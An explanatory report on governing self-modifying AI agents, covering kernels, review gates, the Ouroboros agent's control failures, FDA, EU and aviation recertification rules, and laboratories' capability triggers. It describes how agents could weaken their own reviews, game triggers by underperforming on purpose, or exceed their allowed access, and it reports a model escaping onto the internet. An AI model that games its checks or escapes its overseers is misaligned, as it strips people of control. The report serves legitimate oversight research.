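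This core is weaker than a strictly fixed kernel. The review code is in the same repository as the rest of the agent, and the constitution allows changes to the review's limits after a separate review of the plan. The agent can therefore propose a change to its own review code, which is accepted or rejected under the existing review. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang called this soft protection in their argument about rules inside rewritable programs. One mistaken approval could weaken every later review. Ganesan's kernel would reject such a change without grading it.

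The spending limit and the stop command are much closer to an immutable kernel. The limit is outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools cannot raise it. The stop command goes to a supervising program, which shuts down all the agent's processes before the agent handles the message. Public users cannot trigger a commit or a restart, because the agent's public channels allow only a short list of tools.

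The agent can also change its behaviour by choosing a different model provider. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that a new model may be more capable, refuse fewer requests or cost far more, even if the rest of the agent stays the same. They therefore treat the choice of model as a configuration change that leaves an audit record. A recertification rule that tracked only changes to the agent's code would not cover a change of model.

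Hope's records cover 1,522 reviewed self-editing attempts, and the reviewers blocked 63.5% of recent ones. The review is evidently more than a formality, but the rate doesn't show whether the blocked changes were unsafe or the accepted ones safe. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. An operator could measure these blind spots by submitting some changes with known faults, much as Soni tested a model checker on deliberately broken models.

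One of Hope's repairs changed how it reviewed itself. Its in-depth self-reviews kept failing because they loaded more material than the model could accept. Hope wrote a new procedure that prioritizes the files most closely connected to the rest of the code. This solved the problem, but a harmful change in a poorly connected file might now be easier to overlook.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found no recorded case in which the agent resisted an operator's shutdown. They do not give the number of shutdowns, so this result cannot be turned into a rate. They do report several failures of control in Ouroboros:

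- During one benchmark, the agent had access to the operator's home directory, and repeated attempts at a task could leave files on the operator's real desktop. Later versions use separate folders, but complete isolation would need a stronger sandbox.
- During another, a virtual machine got a new address after a reset. The agent kept using the old address, so tasks running in parallel could act on the wrong machine.
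- After the deletion of nearly all the files in a working copy with unsaved changes, a rescue mechanism started before an operator reset the system.

Reviewing the agent's commits would not have prevented the two benchmark failures, because they came from the agent's surroundings rather than an edit to its code. The rescue was probably useful, but the same mechanism might also restore something an operator had deleted on purpose. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that an agent's own recovery tools may evolve, but the supervising program must keep the power to halt the agent or roll it back.

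Ouroboros also achieved record scores on three benchmarks, but with frozen copies that had self-modification turned off, so the scores are not evidence about the safety of Hope's 161 days of changes. Hope is a single agent, and another copy might have developed differently.

### A fixed boundary that had to change

A smaller experiment ran into a problem with the boundary itself. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance*, Shirbint (2026) took a coding agent through seven cycles of self-modification. In each cycle, the agent looked for one fault in the checks and records around it. If it found one, it stated what would count as a successful repair before building it in a sandbox and testing it. Shirbint then decided whether to adopt the result. The agent could not change earlier versions, the governing rules or the experiment's history, and its model stayed the same.

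The first two cycles added checks for altered or missing files and for breaks in the chain from one version to the next. The third cycle failed its test, which paused the experiment. An investigation found that the integrity rule had treated legitimate activity as tampering. The rule required files to stay identical byte for byte, but some changed during normal operation, for instance because the system kept adding to them.

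After human review, Shirbint adopted a revised boundary that applied only to later cycles. The third cycle still counted as a failure, and work resumed from the version that the second cycle produced. Not applying the revision retroactively is a good precaution, because otherwise an operator could relax a rule to rescue a change that had just failed.

When some files are allowed to change, comparing fingerprints can no longer separate normal activity from tampering in those files. The fourth cycle added a check that rejects a file marked as changeable if the record behind that marking is missing. For a file that should only grow, an operator could use a stricter test. If a log had 10,000 bytes at the last check and has 12,000 now, the fingerprint of its first 10,000 bytes should still match the old one.

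Shirbint adopted the changes from the fourth and fifth cycles. In the sixth and seventh, the agent found no fault that met the criteria and made no change, as the rules allowed. But the same person had designed the rules, run the experiment and approved every change, so human approval gave little protection against the designer's own mistakes, as Shirbint acknowledges. The agent had also helped to write the tests used to judge its work.

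### Who may change the protected part

The three projects give different people, and in one case the agent, the power to change what they protect:

| System | Protected part | Who may change it | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity Machine | Scorers, hidden data, archive, gate and budget | The operator | Edits by hand, outside the gate |
| Ouroboros | Governing files | The agent, if the owner selects pro mode | Review by a panel of models |
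| Ouroboros | Spending limit and stop command | The operator | Direct control, outside the agent's tools |
| Seven-cycle experiment | Integrity boundary | One person | Investigation and review, with effect only on later cycles |

Gong and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which changes to an evaluator or update procedure need approval from an authority that those changes cannot modify or replace. The Infinity Machine and the seven-cycle experiment meet this standard because a person outside the system decides. Ouroboros in pro mode does not, because changes to its review rules are approved by the same review they would alter.

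A change can meet the standard and still be wrong. Ganesan's reversed chip-design score was an operator's mistake that no gate blocked. Ganesan noticed it and cancelled the session before any agent ran. Ouroboros has an advantage here because several models examine each change to its governing files, while the other two projects relied on one person.

Human approval is also easier to sustain for the kernel than for everything else. Hope's commits averaged almost seven a day, which would be a heavy load for a careful reviewer. A stable kernel should need changes much less often. Commercial coding agents handle everyday changes in different ways. According to the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI applies automatically extracted memories or skills only with approval, while Anthropic's Claude Code writes project memories that the user can inspect and edit. In *Agent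 Harnesses Need Their eBPF* (2026), Wang and Akella replace case-by-case approval with a verifier that must prove that an agent-written policy satisfies specified rules before the policy loads.

An operator could combine the better features of these systems when changing the kernel itself. Someone other than the change's author would approve it, after running the new kernel on known good and bad cases and confirming that the good ones score higher. The change would apply only to later decisions, and candidates that failed under the old rule would have to reapply. The running version would also need recertification, as it does after any correction to its tests.

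## How medical, aviation and EU rules re-approve systems that change

Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have been re-approving changed products for decades, and the European Union has written similar rules for AI. Few of these products change themselves, but regulators still have to decide which changes need a new approval.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before sale and expects them to stay largely the same afterwards. Makers generally have to apply again before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hip implants better than AI software, which makers expect to keep retraining. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, though apparently none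 that uses generative AI.

In 2022, Congress let makers seek approval for future changes at the same time as for the device itself. They do this with a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

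- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states how often it expects to make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every copy of the device will get the same ones. The FDA advises makers to list only a few changes, each specific enough to test.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The protocol fixes the pass mark in advance.
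- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol address the risks.

The description is like a rule about what an agent may change, and the protocol is like a gate. The maker runs the protocol but cannot rewrite it on its own, because the FDA expects that a change to the plan will generally need a new application. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorized plan may be selling the device illegally, and the FDA can seize the device.

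### One patient monitor, two retrained models

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

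The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker retrains the model and runs the tests in the protocol, which show significantly fewer false alarms and, with statistical confidence, a sensitivity above 88%. The maker then updates the label, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without asking the FDA.

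In the FDA's second scenario, the maker retrains the model again. The rates of detection and false alarms stay the same, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to add this to the device's approved uses. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker has to apply again. Because the plan's tests measured only detection and false alarms, they could not have revealed the new ability. The FDA would have heard about it only because the maker noticed it and wanted to advertise it.

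Even a listed change can need a new application. In another FDA example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA would require a new application because it approved the change only with the test described in the protocol.

The patient monitor's plan also compares each new version with the original device, so it would catch a slow decline that Ganesan's gate could miss. Similarly, when a new device seeks clearance by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, Congress requires the comparison to use the existing device as it was before any changes under its plan.

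### How many devices have plans, and how they have fared

Few device makers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43, or 5.4%, had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Dabek and colleagues could not identify what deters makers, since both companies with little FDA experience and companies with a lot had obtained plans.

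Predetermined change control plans are becoming more common in radiology, the largest field for medical AI. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which were cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a drop in performance that would trigger retraining. The full plans may cover both, because makers can leave confidential details out of the summaries, but a hospital that reads only the summary cannot tell what would prompt the next change.

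One real update with published results is the second version of Fibresolve, software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The new version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when those data are missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study. The plan required statistical confidence that the new version had not lost 10 percentage points or more in either sensitivity or specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears.

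The new version detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0%, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the percentages imply that the update corrected eight errors and introduced two. The improvement was not statistically significant, but the update met the plan's requirement by a margin wide enough that a slightly worse version could have met it too.

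This is weak evidence about how well the plans work, because some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker and they reused the patients from the original study. A maker that keeps testing updates on the same 300 people will eventually select versions that happen to suit those people. Wu and colleagues' error budgets address this problem.

There is even less evidence on harm. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices, of which 60 were associated with 182 recall events. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, so the first approval apparently misses many problems. But the study did not separate devices with plans from the rest, so its figures cannot show whether approving changes in advance makes devices more or less safe.

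### Substantial modification in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after the system goes on sale or into use that meets two conditions:

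- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the original assessment.
- The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Article 43(4) states explicitly that a change to a system that keeps learning in use is not substantial if the provider specified it at the original assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Suppose the provider of the ranking software documents that it will retrain the model every month and keep the error rate for each group of applicants below a stated limit. Retraining within that limit needs no new assessment. Using the software to choose which employees to dismiss would need one, because that changes its purpose.

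*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the advance description needs. An agent's provider might write that the agent "may revise its own instructions to improve accuracy", which would cover almost any edit to a prompt. An independent assessor could reject such a description, but for most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider assesses its own system.

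Nobody yet knows how the rule will work in practice. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

The duties on providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under a test the Commission proposed in guidelines from July 2025, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the compute (the number of calculations) used to train the original model. The company's duties then cover only the modification.

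Almost no self-modification would reach that level. Suppose the bug-fixing agent from the earlier example trains on 3,000 of its own patches, each 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long, for a total of 6 million tokens. If the original model was trained on 10 trillion tokens using similar compute per token, the threshold is about 3.3 trillion tokens, more than 500,000 times the agent's total. Edits to prompts, tools and harness code use no training compute.

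The Commission designed this test to decide who is legally responsible for a model. It would make a poor trigger for recertification because a model can make effective changes to its own weights without any training, as Fan and colleagues showed.

### Why aviation regulators prefer frozen models

Aviation regulators approve a particular design, and changes to that design need approval too. Under US rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Every other change is major. For a major change, the maker must show that the altered aircraft meets the safety requirements, and if the change is extensive enough, the aircraft needs an entirely new certificate. Minor changes go through a simpler procedure.

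The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept DO-178C, an industry standard for software. It sets the amount of evidence required by the worst failure the software could contribute to, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety). A developer that changes approved software works out which requirements, code and tests the change could affect, then repeats the checks on those. Moving unchanged software to a different aircraft also requires a new assessment, because the same fault may be more dangerous there.

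This method works only if developers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They cannot do that with a neural network, because its behaviour is spread over millions of learned numbers. Retraining may alter all of them at once, so no part of the model is clearly unaffected.

Aviation regulators have concentrated on models that stop learning before approval. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed while in use, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can test each version of a learned system before it flies, but a learning system could drift from the tested version during operation. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models trained beforehand and frozen at approval.

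A developer can still improve a frozen model by training a successor on the ground, testing it and releasing it as a new version. The Exo design, in which an agent edits a draft copy of itself while an approved version does the work, follows much the same procedure. The drawback is that no improvement takes effect until the draft has passed testing.

Re-approval also fails if the examiner does not know about a change. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved as a modification of an older aircraft, had a software function that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. During development, Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the increase, and that key FAA engineers did not know about it. The function contributed to two crashes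 that killed 346 people. A kernel that compares files detects a change whether or not the agent reports it.

The three sets of rules differ most in how they treat a change that someone planned in advance:

| Rules | What needs a new approval | What gets easier treatment | Who checks the easier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, AI-enabled devices | A significant change outside the plan | A listed change made according to the protocol | The maker, with tests the FDA has approved |
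| EU, high-risk AI (from December 2027) | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or an unplanned change of purpose | A change fixed at the original assessment | The provider |
| US aviation | A major change to the design | A minor change, whether planned or not | The maker, by a method the FAA accepts |

### Certificates and credentials for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* adapts recertification to agents with autonomy certificates, which an outside body renews when an agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change. Each certificate caps the agent at one of five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A Level 1 agent helps only when the user asks. A Level 4 agent works alone but stops to get approval before consequential actions. At Level 5, the user can only watch the agent or switch it off in an emergency.

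To find an agent's level, examiners would first give it a set of tasks to do without help. If it reached a chosen success rate, they would class it as Level 5. Otherwise they would repeat the tasks with a user who grants approvals, then one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reached the rate. This could take five rounds, though examiners could save time by starting at the level they expected.

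A self-modifying agent could move up a level by getting better at its work, even with the same tools and permissions. The test would detect this only if something had triggered a renewal. The level is also an imperfect guide to danger, according to the proposal itself. An agent that can earn money by itself once a user clicks "approve" poses about the same risk as one that never asks for approval.

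A certificate has no effect unless something checks it. A credential bound to the agent's configuration makes the check automatic. It could work as follows:

1. When a version passes its tests, the kernel computes a fingerprint of everything the certificate covers, such as the prompt, the tools, the skills and the identity of the model.
2. The kernel issues a credential that contains this fingerprint. The agent needs the credential to reach databases, websites and other services.
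3. At each request, the kernel computes the fingerprint again and compares the two. Changing a single word in the prompt produces a different fingerprint.
4. If they differ, the credential lapses, and the agent has no access until the new version passes.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* applies this idea to an agent's list of skills. The kernel has to compute the fingerprint itself, because an agent that reported its own could keep sending the old one after its skills changed. The scheme misses changes that the fingerprint doesn't cover. For example, if a company rents a model over the internet and the supplier updates it under the same name, the fingerprint doesn't change.

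A matching fingerprint shows which version is making a request, but not whether the request is allowed. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate these two questions and argue for checking every tool use instead of granting one broad permission at the start. A bug-fixing agent with a valid credential might still try to delete a repository that nobody asked it to touch. The system would have to trace the deletion to a person who had the authority to order it and had delegated it to the agent.

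### Where the analogy fails

Agents can change much faster than medical devices or aircraft. Hope, the long-running copy of Ouroboros, saved almost seven changes to itself per day. If an outside examiner needed a day to re-approve each version, the backlog would grow by about six versions daily and exceed 2,000 within a year. The examiner could instead test one combined version each week, as aviation's approach suggests, and the versions in between would stay in the sandbox. Or the examiner could approve a plan once and leave the daily tests to the kernel, which is closer to the FDA's approach.

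In medicine and aviation, a company chooses the changes and is accountable for them. If it cuts corners, regulators can question its engineers and take its product off the market. An agent that chooses its own changes does not face these consequences, so the penalties have to fall on its operator. The agent can also try hundreds of edits and keep whichever one fits the wording of the plan and passes the tests. This kind of search does not arise with a patient monitor, because the monitor does not choose its own updates. The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates, but it notes their added complexity and suggests that makers set limits on what the software may change.

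Advance approval also assumes that the maker can list what will change. This is realistic for a device with one purpose, but even the FDA's imaginary monitor learned to predict emergencies when its maker had planned only to reduce false alarms. A general-purpose agent can change in far more unexpected ways. A coding agent that became able to break into other computers might still fix the same 150 bugs and pass the same 20 permission tests. To catch this, its plan would need to include tests for abilities unrelated to its job, as AI laboratories do with their capability thresholds.

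The FDA has not yet decided how to deal with such systems. As Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 asking for comments on generative AI devices, including agents. The discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

An operator who wants to use a change control plan now could base it on permissions instead of abilities. The bug-fixing agent's plan might let it skip a full examination after any prompt edit that passes the tests and gives it no new tools, credentials or network access. A kernel can check exactly whether the agent has gained any of these permissions, even when nobody can list all the edited agent's new abilities. This restriction limits what the agent can do with a dangerous new ability before the next full examination, although it does not detect the ability.

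## Testing frontier models again when their capability rises

A fingerprint shows that an agent has changed, but not whether it can now do something new. AI laboratories therefore also use capability triggers, which require new testing once some measure of ability passes a set threshold, whether or not anyone has called the change dangerous.

The measure has to be easy enough to track constantly and has to rise when danger might be rising, but it doesn't have to detect danger itself. Suppose the company with the bug-fixing agent last ran its extensive tests, for skills such as breaking into other computers, when the agent fixed 150 of 180 bugs. It could repeat them once a version fixes 165. The version with new weights fixed 171, so it would have triggered the tests even if everyone thought it had only become better at debugging. But an agent that improved only at hacking would not trigger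 them, so the choice of measure matters a lot.

### What a trigger could measure

Laboratories and their critics have suggested five main measures, each with its own blind spots:

| Measure | What it misses | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better algorithms, and any change to prompts, tools or memory | Leave some of the training out of the count |
| Benchmark scores | Abilities outside the tasks, and gains beyond the top score | Make the model underperform on purpose |
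| Elapsed time | How much has changed since the last test | Start using a much stronger model just after a test |
| Share of AI research automated | Whether the automation speeds up progress | Redefine which work counts as automated |
| Perplexity | Skills that don't come from predicting text | Choose favourable text, or improve the model by other means |

Training compute is easy to record in advance, but it doesn't capture improvements in algorithms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes an example year in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a trigger set at four times the raw compute would fire after about 15 months, when effective compute had grown 16-fold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*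 (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Benchmark scores are closer to what an operator wants to know, but models reach the top of the scale. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability. The evaluator METR has the same difficulty with public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

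A fixed testing schedule is hard to manipulate, and it covers models that a laboratory uses only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one fixed month. But a fixed interval gives less protection as progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example, effective compute triples between two tests six months apart. If the pace doubled, it would grow ninefold in the same period.

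The share of research that AI does depends heavily on how it is measured. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code the company merges but lead only 26% of its AI research and development. Neither figure directly shows how much faster research becomes. If AI made 26% of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, projects would finish only about 1.35 times as fast.

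Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that come next in a text. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 1/4, so the perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Unlike a benchmark score, perplexity has no pass mark that every good model soon reaches.

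Compute and perplexity have a serious weakness for self-modifying agents, because both describe the model and not the agent built around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on real software problems from 20% to 50% without changing its model, so neither number would have changed. To catch such a gain, an operator has to test the whole agent, with its current tools and memory.

### The laboratories' current rules

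Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an additional analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

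Comparing a new model with those already analysed prevents a series of small steps from adding up unnoticed, as they could in Ganesan's gate. But a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, also counts as a public analysis, so a short analysis there can raise the baseline for the next comparison.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set numerical triggers for testing. The first, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The 2025 version called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements to a finished model. The current wording covers gains that a compute count would miss, but Anthropic has to judge which gains are significant. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer ultimately decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

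The consequences have changed too. The older policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

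OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The Critical level matters more for self-improvement because a model can help build its successor without being released. OpenAI applies the framework to new frontier models before release, to agents that substantially advance the frontier even if it uses them only internally, and to updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. The first version, from 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

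Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 uses early-warning tests to check whether a model is approaching a critical capability level. It calls for a further assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities. Google DeepMind (2025) also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach a critical level for AI research. In April 2026, the company added "tracked" capability levels, which are meant to identify some risks earlier.

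The three companies define their thresholds for self-improvement differently:

| Company | Threshold based on ability | Threshold based on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | None |
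| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | A generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind (2025 definitions) | A model can automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | AI use speeds up progress substantially beyond historical rates |

OpenAI's pace threshold would be triggered very late. After four months at five times the 2024 speed, the company would have made as much progress as in 20 months at the old rate.

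*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's framework for never defining which safeguards would satisfy the Critical level. It also finds that self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 report without an outside evaluator. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes internal judgment and limited outside accountability, but considers the 2026 update an improvement overall.

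Thresholds written in words also lead to disputes about whether a model has crossed them. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said an OpenAI model had escaped onto the internet through an unknown vulnerability and attacked another company. He thought OpenAI should either call this Critical or explain how its threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability.

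OpenAI has since applied the cyber threshold more cautiously. It announced that test results and expert assessments could not rule out Critical capabilities in a newer model. Under such a rule, uncertainty leads to more safeguards, much as a fail-closed gate blocks an action when a check is missing.

### The threshold Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic's pace threshold can be met before the acceleration is visible, because the company may count a doubling that it expects. Anthropic decided on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold on that basis. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the decision in an amended prospectus for the company's share offering, where Anthropic based it on future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2 itself to have met the threshold, according to that model's system card, dated 9 November.

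Forecasts help because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. But Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to assess them, and has not named the future models it has in mind.

METR had just spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic estimating how much faster its models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic tunes its models less closely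 to benchmarks than its rivals do, or because its own earlier figures were too low.

That range extends well to both sides of 2, so the benchmarks alone can't establish whether progress has doubled. With these figures, an operator would retest if the rule is to do so unless a doubling can be ruled out, but not if the rule requires proof of a doubling. A trigger should specify in advance which rule applies, because that choice matters more here than refining the index.

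The cause of the acceleration is even harder to measure than its pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) is more sceptical of the whole idea and points to the timing, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

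The trigger may also have fired late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated that figures in the private version of the Risk Report implied an acceleration of 1.97. However, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold.

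Anthropic does not have to stop when a model meets the threshold. It plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and "eyes on everything", which would mean logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for threats from people or models. It must also have an outside expert review any heavily redacted risk report covering a model that meets the threshold. Anthropic based its decision on models that don't exist yet, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies to any model it has now.

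### Proposals to pace the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would make some of these voluntary steps mandatory. They would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. They would also limit the speed of self-improvement by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

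The wait is a form of recertification for the development process, because it puts an examination between one generation and the next. Its length seems about right for a serious review, given METR's 11 weeks (77 days). But somebody has to define "much stronger", and the comparison should be with the last model that outsiders fully examined. Otherwise a company could avoid the wait by making each model only slightly stronger than the one before.

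In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

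Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures a few days later and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This training can make a model much better at long projects without improving its text prediction. An independent body could stop companies from choosing favourable text by testing every model on the same secret passages, but the test still wouldn't detect such gains. Kaplan works for a competitor, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's results support the objection that perplexity misses important gains.

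Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in force:

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
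- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release would not by itself control a model that a company uses only for its own research. The SAFE AI Act comes closer, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If progress continued at twice its earlier pace, companies would make as much progress in that time as they previously made in three years.

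David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The charge has some force, since a large laboratory can afford resident evaluators more easily than a new one. It applies less well to the 60-to-90-day wait, which would mainly delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

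Other critics want companies to have less say in the rules. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. A company can weaken regulation without opposing it, so the choice of measure and examiner deserves as much scrutiny as the strictness of the limit.

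### Drawing the line by how a system is set up

All these plans have to distinguish self-improvement from ordinary software development, in which programmers have long used tools to build better tools. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. These questions shift attention from a model's score to what people have connected it to.

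Ginns and colleagues define self-improvement as fully recursive when people take no part in any of four steps: proposing a change to the system or its successor, making the change, evaluating it and putting it into use. An operator could check whether a system meets this definition. An immutable kernel breaks this loop by taking evaluation and deployment away from the system.

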